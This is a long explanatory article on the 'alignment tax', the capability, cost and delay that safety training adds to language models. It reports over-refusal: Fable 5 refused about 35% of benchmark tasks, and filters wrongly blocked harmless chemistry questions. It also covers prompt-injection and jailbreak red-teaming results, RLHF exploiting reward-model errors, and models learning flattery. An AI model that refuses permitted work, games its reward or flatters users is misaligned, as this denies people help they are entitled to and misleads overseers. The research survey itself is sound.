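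The table probably exaggerates the improvement. The test prompts came from automated attackers that OpenAI had instructed to break earlier GPT models, so we would expect those models to score low. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that the new models had only learned to recognise one attacker's style.

Resistance to indirect prompt injection has improved as well. On a set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. The Decoder reports that on Gray Swan's test, the same measure fell from 5.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. The two companies may not have used the same attacks, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Opus 5 also withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, but with a test of that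 size, its true failure rate could still be about 2%.

### The cost of adversarial training

Adversarial training lowers an image classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, but in experiments by Howe's group, language models' accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or rose. Those were narrow tasks, and a general-purpose model has more abilities that adversarial training could harm. In Elimadi's experiment with GPT-2 Small, adversarial training hardly affected one task but made the model clearly worse at another.

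The main published example for a large model is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained against GPT-Red's prompt injections. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker and a group of defending models trained together. A defender earned its reward by both resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so refusing everything was not a good strategy. OpenAI reports that normal capabilities were unaffected and that it tested for unnecessary refusals, but its announcement gives no figures for either.

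Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run for a language model. OpenAI can spread that computation across several models by reusing the same attacker, but a smaller developer might not be able to afford to train one.

GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1% of harmless biology requests, while the GPT-6 models refused between 2.2% and 4.2%, still well below GPT-5.5's 8.3%. OpenAI changed many things between generations, so adversarial training may not be responsible for the increase. On a broader set of sensitive topics, the GPT-6 models handled harmful requests more safely and also refused fewer harmless ones. The older models were therefore not on the Pareto frontier, and some of their refusals of harmless requests were not needed for safety.

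Other releases look more like trade-offs between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. In Anthropic's tests, the later Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

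The number of harmless requests a model refuses also depends on how well it can recognise them. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested Claude models on screening biological sequences. Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of toxins and 37.6% of harmless sequences, while Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of toxins but only 6.6% of harmless sequences. Haiku 4.5 refused no sequences of either kind. The test didn't measure robustness, because nobody was trying to trick the models, but it shows that two models can refuse similar shares of dangerous material while blocking very different amounts of legitimate work.

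### The cost of a separate filter

A developer can instead filter the model's inputs and outputs without changing its weights. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that check both and block anything that appears to break the rules. The main model's answers to requests that pass the filter are as good as before, but every request requires extra computation, users may wait longer, and some harmless requests get no answer. In Anthropic's tests, the filters increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

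The effect on individual users can differ greatly from that average. The filters wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of the much harder ones from GPQA. A research chemist might therefore find the filter a serious obstacle, while someone asking for recipes would hardly notice it. Larger filters generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness but took more computation, so the mistakes are partly due to limited resources.

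If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks will be harmless. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of them while wrongly blocking 0.5% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that check the main model's internal activations for cybersecurity misuse. The main model has already computed these activations, so reading them should take much less computation than running a second language model over the text. But OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

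For a user, a blocked request can be as bad as an incapable model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long assignments. It flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology", and Opus 4.8 took over partway through. Fable 5 may have been able to do those tasks, but users got some or all of the work from Opus 4.8 instead.

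### Comparison with image classifiers

Some findings from image models also hold for language models. Ordinary scaling gives unreliable protection, training on attacks gives much more, and that protection weakens when new attacks differ from those used in training. Attacks also transfer between models. In tests with attacks from Gray Swan's later competition, those that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much less robust model, worked on Opus 4.5. Shared non-robust features partly explain why attacks transfer between image networks. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that language models share weaknesses in how they learn to follow instructions, which would be a different cause.

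OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests from accounts it considers high-risk, so one model can be strict with some users and more permissive with others. This is similar to Hou and Liu's image network, which takes the attack budget as an extra input.

Robustness scores are harder to compare for language models than for image classifiers. For images, robust accuracy is measured against a fixed set of allowed changes, and researchers can sometimes prove that no attack within that set works. Nobody can list every text an attacker might write, so a language model's score covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Without a budget ε, neither the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues' measurements of the distance between classes apply directly.

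Robustness and capability may also conflict for different reasons in image classifiers and language models. To resist adversarial inputs, an image classifier may have to ignore faint patterns that help it with ordinary photographs. A language model usually doesn't have to give up anything similar to resist a prompt injection, because a stranger's instructions in an email have no authority over the task, and ignoring them serves the user better.

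Preventing misuse is harder because a toxicologist and a poisoner can send the same question, and a model that sees only the text can't tell them apart. If 1% of the people who ask it are malicious, the model must either refuse the other 99% or help the 1%. More capability or training can't remove this conflict, just as it can't separate the identical inputs in Tsipras and colleagues' toy task. Resolving it takes more information, which a developer may be able to get by checking who is asking. OpenAI does this for biology, and lets organisations it has vetted get riskier answers than other users can.

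## How much capability does alignment training cost?

Making a model resist attacks and keeping its reasoning readable also reduce capability, but most measurements of the alignment tax concern the training that makes a language model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In published experiments, this training has lowered scores on reasoning tests by anywhere from nothing to about half. Much of this variation comes from differences in the training data and method.

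### Lost performance, extra expense and delay

According to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea of an alignment tax came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Paul Christiano, also an AI safety researcher, popularized the term. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, cites a 2017 article by Yudkowsky about added development time, whereas most later studies measure lost benchmark scores. Christiano distinguished efforts to reduce the tax from efforts to get developers to accept it.

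*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) separates lost performance, development expense and delay before release. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly compares alignment proposals by performance, cost and date.

Leike suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computation, or "tax", that an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it writes 1.3 answers on average, a tax of 30%. Leike's post gives 40%, apparently by counting all four answers as extra. The measure fails if training has removed an ability, because more attempts won't bring it back.

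Development expense includes computation, researchers' time and payments to the people who rate answers. Computation was a small part for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised training and 60 for reinforcement learning, together under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day.) Leike's rough guess for the total development cost is 5–20% of GPT-3's, most of it independent of the model's size. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but by late 2022 OpenAI could get a fairly good model in three by reusing code and data.

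### The first measurements

OpenAI trained InstructGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compared the model's answers, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and the language model learned to write answers that the second model rated highly. After this training, its scores fell on some question-answering and translation benchmarks. Leike reports that mixing pretraining data into the RLHF training recovered most but not all of the loss.

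People nevertheless preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A model can therefore become much more useful to its users even when its score on a benchmark falls.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) gave models a prompt meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless. The prompt made smaller models significantly worse at programming problems, but it made models with 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. On Lambada, a word-prediction test, the prompt caused a small loss that hardly depended on model size, and changing the test's format affected scores much more.

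A prompt can lower a model's performance but can't erase what it has learned, because the weights stay the same. RLHF changes the weights, and Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern with it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. After RLHF, small models did worse on a wide range of tests. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better than before on questions without worked examples, and as well as before on questions with them. Worked examples show what kind of answer to give, so the improvement without them may come from interpreting the request better rather than from new knowledge or skill.

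### Averaging the weights from before and after

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a model with 3 billion parameters got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension as its alignment reward rose. Its common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. The group tried several remedies, including stopping training early, penalising changes to the weights and training only a small set of added weights. All of them preserved ability but lowered the reward.

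Nearly all of them also did worse than a very simple method, which averages each weight's values from before and after RLHF:

averaged weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after

If a weight was 0.50 before alignment training and 0.60 after, averaging with α = 0.2 gives 0.52. Averaging needs no further training, so a developer can try many values of α with little compute. Replaying old pretraining data, as OpenAI had done, was less effective than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much old data as alignment data. The replayed data was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, too little to cover everything the model had learned.

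Averaging only the first third of the layers raised both the reward and the benchmark scores. Lin and colleagues argue that this works because early layers compute basic features, such as representations of words, that both kinds of task need. The two versions of the model rely on partly different features, so a mixture is less likely to fail when one of them does. They prove this only for a simplified classifier, so for language models the explanation is plausible but unproven.

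Lin and colleagues then chose a separate α for each third of the network. On Zephyr-7B-β, an open model that its developers had already aligned, this raised the win rate against GPT-4's answers from 8.10% to 9.32%, reading comprehension from 37.47 to 38.93 and translation from 36.55 to 37.23. The published model could therefore have kept more of its capability without a lower win rate. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't eliminate the alignment tax.

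### Safety training for reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length lose the most capability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful questions. One version used examples with short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal. The other used examples from the SafeChain dataset, which included long reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of mathematics and science questions, and the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

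| Stage | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.76% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.40% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on blunt refusals | 32.49% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on refusals with reasoning | 56.31% | 30.8% |

Training on blunt refusals made the model almost completely safe by this measure, but left it worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training. One likely cause is that the model learned to keep its reasoning short on everything, including mathematics. Training on data with reasoning lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a point for each point of harm removed, compared with half a point for blunt refusals. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model trained on data with reasoning still answered almost a third of the harmful questions.

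Results for two other models make the advantage of reasoned data less certain. Training on this data lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score on the GPQA science questions by only 1.0 point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO32B's GPQA score fell by 8.1 points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues suspect that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would write itself, since another DeepSeek model produced SafeChain. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies this idea by rewriting safety data to suit the model. It also cites work by Zhang and co-authors in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and ability, so long reasoning is probably not the most important factor.

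Huang and colleagues write that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. In their safety stage, they trained the model on refusals for five passes and included no mathematics to keep the earlier skill in use. DeepSeek describes its final stage as improving harmlessness and reasoning together. Huang and colleagues' safety measure is also crude. One of the questions the model was supposed to refuse asks what "the f word" is in Spanish.

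### Keeping safety updates away from capabilities

Newer methods try to find out which changes to the weights would harm a model's abilities, and avoid making them. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, do this layer by layer. A layer multiplies its input activations by a matrix of weights, W. They run 1,000 common-sense, mathematics and programming examples through the model and collect the activations in a matrix K. If safety training changes the weights by Δ, and ΔK = 0, then

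(W + Δ)K = WK

and the layer's output on those examples stays the same. For instance, if general tasks only ever use the first of a layer's two inputs, training can change the weights on the second input freely. Real activations use almost every direction at least slightly, so Niu and colleagues count a direction as free if the examples hardly use it. The protection is therefore approximate. It also has a price, since collecting more examples preserved abilities better but left less room to improve safety.

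The table compares their method, NSPO, with three others. The harm columns give the share of harmful requests from HarmBench that succeeded, and the mathematics columns give accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school problems. DPO-S trains directly on pairs of safer and less safe answers.

| Safety training | Llama3-8B, harm | Llama3-8B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, harm | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
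| None added | 7.50% | 75.44% | 13.83% | 81.65% |
| DPO-S | 5.67% | 62.55% | 18.33% | 80.67% |
| W-DOOR | 2.81% | 71.11% | 0.51% | 57.85% |
| BFPO | 4.16% | 78.32% | 11.33% | 83.85% |
| NSPO | 0.18% | 76.42% | 0.50% | 81.96% |

On this test, W-DOOR and NSPO made Qwen2.5-7B equally safe, but W-DOOR lowered its mathematics score by 24 points and NSPO didn't lower it at all. Most of W-DOOR's loss was therefore due to the method and wasn't necessary for that level of safety. The same method can also affect models of similar size differently. DPO-S caused a loss of 13 points in one model and one point in the other. Across seven ability tests, NSPO's largest loss was 2.9 points, for Llama3-8B on following instructions. The main comparison didn't test whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is a common way for safety training to make a model less useful.

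In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work with gradients instead of activations. They compute the direction of weight change that would most affect performance on a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers, then remove that component from each safety update. If the safety update is (3, 4) and only the first coordinate affects helpfulness, the weights change by (0, 4). The direction shifts during training, so they recalculate it every few steps.

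Two stages of ordinary safety training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 64.3% to 51.9%. With the correction, the score was 64.0%, and the model refused harmful requests about as well as without it. Llama3.1-8B's score fell from 67.3% to 43.3% without the correction and to 57.7% with it, which is still a loss of almost ten points.

Sun and colleagues' headline figure is harder to interpret because it is an average of percentage changes, which gives great weight to tests where the starting score was close to zero. They report that the average gain over ten tests rose from 33.98% to 42.74% on Qwen2.5-7B. About 7.5 of the 8.8 extra points come from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, where the corrected model scored 3.03% and the uncorrected one 0.53%. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual scores. On MMLU, the corrected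 model did slightly worse.

The correction reduces the loss of capability but also makes training slower. Supervised safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes without it and 2 hours 56 minutes with it, while mixing in general data took over four hours. On Qwen2.5-7B, NSPO made each training step about 8% longer than in the same training without protection.

Both groups started from models that their developers had already trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The experiments therefore measure only the capability lost during additional safety training, not any lost during the original alignment training.

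An average can also hide a severe loss on one task. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), training on preferences left a model's ability to extract information intact, lowered its score on producing structured data by 3.5 points, and had a catastrophic effect on a routing task. The training data included no extraction examples but 171 relevant to the structured-data task, so the model forgetting whatever the new data leaves out doesn't explain this pattern.

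Developers may be able to avoid some of the interference by starting alignment during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the pretraining data to improve a model's alignment, and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, but not assuming that usefulness must fall. The effect of correcting one failure after another over a model's lifetime is less clear. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a simplified model in which every correction reduces capability, but doesn't test whether real corrections do so or whether the losses add up.

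### A geometric theory

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, tries to predict the tax from a model's internal activations. The theory treats safety and a capability as two directions in activation space, much as work on superposition treats features. Alignment training shifts the activations by some vector whose length is at most B, because developers usually penalise training that moves a model far from its starting point. The safety gain, ΔS, is the distance the shift covers in the safety direction, and the capability change, ΔC, is the distance it covers in the capability direction. If the angle between the directions is α, the largest possible safety gain for a given capability change is

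ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

Suppose B = 1 and the angle is 120 degrees, so that cos α = −0.5 and sin α = 0.87. If the developer accepts a capability change of −0.5, the safety gain is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, the maximum for this budget. If the developer allows no change in capability, the first term is zero and the gain is 0.87. The table gives the results for three angles.

| Angle | Capability change at maximum safety | Safety gain with capability fixed | Young's tax rate |
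|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

The tax rate in the last column is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability direction, which is cos² α for a single capability. It correctly shows how much safety the developer gives up by holding capability fixed, since √(1 − 0.25) = 0.87 of the safety gain remains at both 60 and 120 degrees. But squaring removes the sign, so the rate is the same at both angles even though training for safety alone makes the model more capable at 60 degrees and less capable at 120.

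Young acknowledges that improving a capability can sometimes help safety, but still predicts that each capability will fall in proportion to its tax rate. The paper also describes an angle of zero as an unavoidable trade-off, but at that angle the formula becomes ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. The unavoidable trade-off occurs at 180 degrees. Using cos α instead of its square would distinguish capability losses from gains.

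The theory also predicts how the tax rate should change as models get wider. If unrelated features point in random directions, the rate is approximately

τ ≈ τ₀ + m′ / d

Here d is the number of dimensions and m′ is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only because the network has limited space. With 40 such capabilities, the second term is 0.01 in 4,000 dimensions and 0.005 in 8,000. This term stops shrinking if m′ grows as fast as d. The first term, τ₀, comes from the data and does not depend on d. Young expects it to be above zero for persuasive writing, which takes the same skills as manipulation, and for chemistry, where the same knowledge can be used to make medicines or poisons. Arithmetic and translation should have only the second term.

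This matches the distinction between conflicts caused by the task and conflicts caused by limited resources, but the missing sign matters here too. Two random directions are as likely to be 60 degrees apart as 120, so the part that shrinks with width should include about as many benefits as costs.

Young leaves testing the split to future work, and nobody seems to have published a test by December 2026. A test would require measuring the angles in a family of models of different widths before alignment training. Sun and colleagues' results on three sizes of Qwen2.5 come closest, but they are mixed. After preference training, the loss on IFEval was 6.5 points in the smallest model, 2.2 in the middle one and 1.1 in the largest. After supervised safety training, the losses were 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points, in the same order. The models also gained different amounts of safety, and nobody measured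 the angles.

The theory holds only for small changes, and Lin and colleagues' averaging results may fall outside that range. In the theory, moving a fifth of the way from the old weights to the new ones gives about a fifth of the safety gain and a fifth of the capability loss, but averaging the two sets of weights improved both alignment and ability in some of their models. The theory also covers average behaviour rather than behaviour under attack, where Young expects the tax to be higher. Finally, it takes the safety direction as given, so if developers train towards a poor definition of safety, the tax could be low and the model still unsafe.

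### The cost of delay

A developer can also delay a model to improve its alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

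The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive as a result. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median of two to three days but thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is much shorter than six weeks largely because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and better methods developed in that time can make up for much of the late start.

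Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A shorter wait can therefore delay capabilities more if it slows the research itself and the delays add up across models.

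These estimates concern when capabilities arrive, so they don't measure the revenue or market position a company loses by waiting. Developers also use delays for several purposes, which makes it hard to say how much of a delay to count as alignment tax. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer, partly to gather more evidence that its models were aligned.

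## What do the image-classifier results imply for arguments about the alignment tax?

The alignment tax matters largely because AI developers compete with one another. The usual argument has three premises:

1. Making an AI system safe lowers its performance, raises its price or delays its release.
2. Customers and investors favour systems that are better, cheaper or earlier.
3. Neither the law nor demand for safety makes up the difference.

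If all three are true, unsafe systems will gain an advantage over safe ones. Image classifiers provide the most carefully measured example of such a tradeoff, but they are evidence about alignment only if the tradeoff there has similar causes.

### Delay and the race to the bottom

Yudkowsky's 2017 article *Aligning adds time* compares two projects with the same ideas and computing power. One hurries but is careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of building an aligned AI, while the other takes every shortcut. Yudkowsky expects the careful project to take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less, so if the careless project took three years, he would expect the careful one to take at least four and a half.

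The article bases this on ordinary engineering. Most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding, and NASA has spent 100 times the usual amount per line on some nearly bug-free software. Engineers don't know in advance which part will fail, so they have to strengthen all of them. This argument doesn't require alignment and capability to conflict inside the model, because an aligned model could be just as capable as an unaligned one and still be finished too late.

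Christiano's version, in *Desiderata for AI alignment*, is that if keeping reliable control of an AI makes it less efficient, whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will by default build the most efficient systems. Regulation could prevent this within a country, but a less careful country might then overtake it. Christiano thinks that society will accept some loss of efficiency, but that a larger loss makes coordination harder. An alignment method would meet his standard if the share of resources it needs falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful.

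### Can alignment pay for itself?

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that safety doesn't have to reduce performance. Its main example is RLHF, which made models less toxic and much more useful. Every leading company adopted it, including some that, according to the post, may care little about alignment. If more techniques worked like this, competition would push companies to adopt them, and in the best case a technique would improve models so much that nobody could compete without it.

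*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* defines an alignment windfall as an investment that a company expects to help align future AI and to pay off within 3–12 months. The article classifies adversarial robustness in image models as a tax, and RLHF and interpretability tools as windfalls. It comes from Elicit, whose research assistant splits a task into steps that are easier to supervise. Elicit's customers risk their reputations when they rely on its answers, so transparency makes the product more valuable.

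RLHF is weaker evidence for a negative tax than it looks, because it usually rewards helpfulness and harmlessness together. One person who replied to the negative-tax post suspects that training for helpfulness alone would not harm capabilities and might improve them. The relevant comparison is between a model trained to be both helpful and harmless and one trained equally well to be helpful only. The post instead compares GPT-4 after RLHF with the raw pretrained model, and any gains in that comparison may come entirely from the helpfulness training.

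Another reply is that alignment research could make AI more useful on average while the easiest dangerous system remained easier to build than the easiest safe one. Gains in usefulness from today's methods are therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's forecast.

### From image classifiers to alignment

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, calls the accuracy lost to robust training a "robustness tax" and compares it to the alignment tax. In 2022, the best method for provable robustness on ImageNet had 84% clean accuracy, putting it four years behind ordinary networks, which had reached that level in 2018.

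Comparing image classifiers with language models is reasonable because the same mechanism could operate in both. An image classifier can improve its test score by using any pattern that predicts the right answer, so forbidding some useful patterns can lower the score. Similarly, a language model trained on people's ratings may learn to flatter because flattery earns higher ratings. Training it not to flatter will then lower its ratings.

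*Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby* adds that both fields try to teach a machine something people can do but can't write down. People can recognise a tortoise or a cruel act without being able to define either. In both fields, a model can agree with people on almost every ordinary case and still fail on rare ones that an attacker can find by searching.

However, a limit on pixel changes only roughly captures what people want. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, some permitted attacks changed what the picture showed, so part of the measured shortfall in robust accuracy came from the definition of robustness. Alignment tests have this problem too. When a test counts refusing to translate a swear word as safe, a model that passes it loses some usefulness for no gain in safety.

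The lost accuracy may also come from patterns that users wouldn't want the model to rely on. Suppose a network detects pneumonia partly from marks left by one hospital's scanner. Training it to ignore the marks lowers its test score but may make it more accurate at other hospitals. The developer could still lose sales to a competitor that advertises the higher score.

Finally, alignment research has no theorem comparable to the one by Tsipras and colleagues, which specifies the data, the attack and the correct answer exactly. Young's geometric theory comes closest, but it assumes that safety corresponds to a known direction in the model's activations. The image results therefore make an alignment tax plausible, but they don't establish that one must exist or how large it would be.

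Robustness also affects alignment directly. RLHF training tends to exploit mistakes in the reward model, which scores the answers, much as an attacker would. FAR.AI's article rates the risk of this as high. If the reward model were made robust to prevent this, the robustness tax would be a loss of accuracy in that model. Customers never use the reward model, so the tax would affect the product only if less accurate ratings made training worse.

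Greater capability may not solve this problem. FAR.AI researchers trained an opponent that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97% of games. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. In 2023, the article gave subjective estimates of a 20% chance of solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms society and a 35% chance of never solving it.

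A low measured alignment tax is good news only if the safety is real, because a defence that preserves accuracy but fails against determined attackers doesn't show how much accuracy an effective one would lose. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires* (2025) notes that most new heuristic defences for neural networks failed later tests, often against attacks that already existed when the defences were published. It warns that the same could happen with language models.

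### What the cause means for policy and research

The competition argument doesn't depend on the conflict between robustness and capability being fundamental. Suppose two companies have equal budgets, and one spends a third of its budget on adversarial training while the other spends that third on capability. The first company's model will probably be less capable this year, even if unlimited data would eventually remove the conflict.

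But the cause of the alignment tax determines what would reduce it. If current methods cause it, research can remove it, and publishing a better method removes it for every developer. Niu and colleagues' comparison of safety training methods shows how much the choice of method can matter.

If the cause is limited resources, governments could pay for shared data or computing power. That would help careful developers compete only if the gap between safe and unsafe models of equal cost shrinks as budgets grow. Howe and colleagues' results on language models are discouraging, because defenders had to increase their spending faster than attackers did. If attackers' spending grew in line with the cost of developing models, defence would take a growing share of that cost, which is the opposite of what Christiano hopes for.

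If the task itself makes the conflict unavoidable, better training won't remove it. Somebody has to either decide how much performance to give up or change the task, for instance by checking who is asking a dangerous question.

Developers may also be able to reduce the risk without making the model robust. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most real applications may not immediately need adversarially robust models, because other design choices can deal with the threat. For instance, a factory that inspects parts with its own locked camera gives outsiders little chance to alter the images. Restricting access to the inputs works less well for a public chatbot, which has to accept text from strangers.

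### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

If safety scores rise as models become more capable, developers might seem to get safety without extra effort. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this relationship in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, put the tests on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. They used this sum, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score.

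They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking correlated with the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are identical, and −100% means they are reversed. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Higher scores mean safer models throughout the table.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
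|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that a judge model prefers | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists them | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

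Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely tracked capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Among 63 adversarially trained image classifiers, they found that ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, but −41.8% with accuracy under an attack of size 8/255. Networks trained against weaker attacks tend to be more accurate on clean images and less robust at 8/255, so including networks trained against attacks of different strengths could produce the negative correlation.

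A safety score can even improve while the property it is supposed to measure gets worse. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, is the sum of two terms (lower is better). For a model that always reports the same confidence c and is right a fraction a of the time, it is

(a − c)² + a(1 − a)

The Brier score, where lower is better, combines calibration error with a second term that is lower for more accurate models. A model that is 70% accurate and 70% confident is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. A model that is 90% accurate and 99% confident is overconfident but scores about 0.10, because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues recommend measuring only calibration error, which had little correlation with accuracy.

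A high correlation between capability and a safety property across models doesn't show that developers can improve the property without giving up capability. The more capable models may also have had more safety training, and the two can rise together across models even when each developer has to trade one for the other at a fixed budget.

Even if a safety property improves with capability, it may still need separate work. A ranking doesn't show whether any model is safe enough. If three increasingly capable models resist 10%, 11% and 12% of attacks, the rank correlation between capability and robustness is perfect, but all three models are easy to break. More capable models are also given more tasks. If a new model makes half as many harmful mistakes per task but people give it ten times as many tasks, the total number of harmful mistakes rises fivefold.

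Ren and colleagues suggest that researchers set aside problems that scaling will probably solve and work on those that will persist. This is sensible if the benchmark used to tell them apart measures the right thing and scaling brings the improvement soon enough. The ETHICS benchmark, for example, tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, not whether it will avoid it.

The correlations also depend on how developers trained the models. In 2024, more capable models were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, but in 2026 GPT-6 Astra was the most capable and most resistant of OpenAI's three GPT-6 models. A negative correlation therefore doesn't prove a lasting conflict either.

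### Incompetence that looks like danger

Measurement errors can create a false link between safety and capability. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on harmless tasks, then gave them 1,840 harmful prompts. Another model, Llama Guard, judged whether the answers were safe.

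One task consisted of multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. After training on it, a version of Qwen-3-4B also answered most harmful prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm. The most accurate version had a measured harm rate of 48.7%, up from 27.0% before fine-tuning, and at least part of the increase probably came from this mislabelling.

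The results also depended on the test. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was less harmful than before on one set of prompts and more harmful on another.

They also tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts fine-tuning changes to fit the direction of the model's original alignment training. On a set of science questions, the safest version of Llama-3.2-1B had a harm rate of 6.0%, compared with 10.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy was 46.3% instead of 55.4%. On school mathematics, SafeLoRA raised Qwen-3-4B's accuracy from 72.8% to 79.1% and lowered its harm rate from 8.5% to 6.9%. SafeLoRA therefore had a positive alignment tax in the first case and a negative one in the second.

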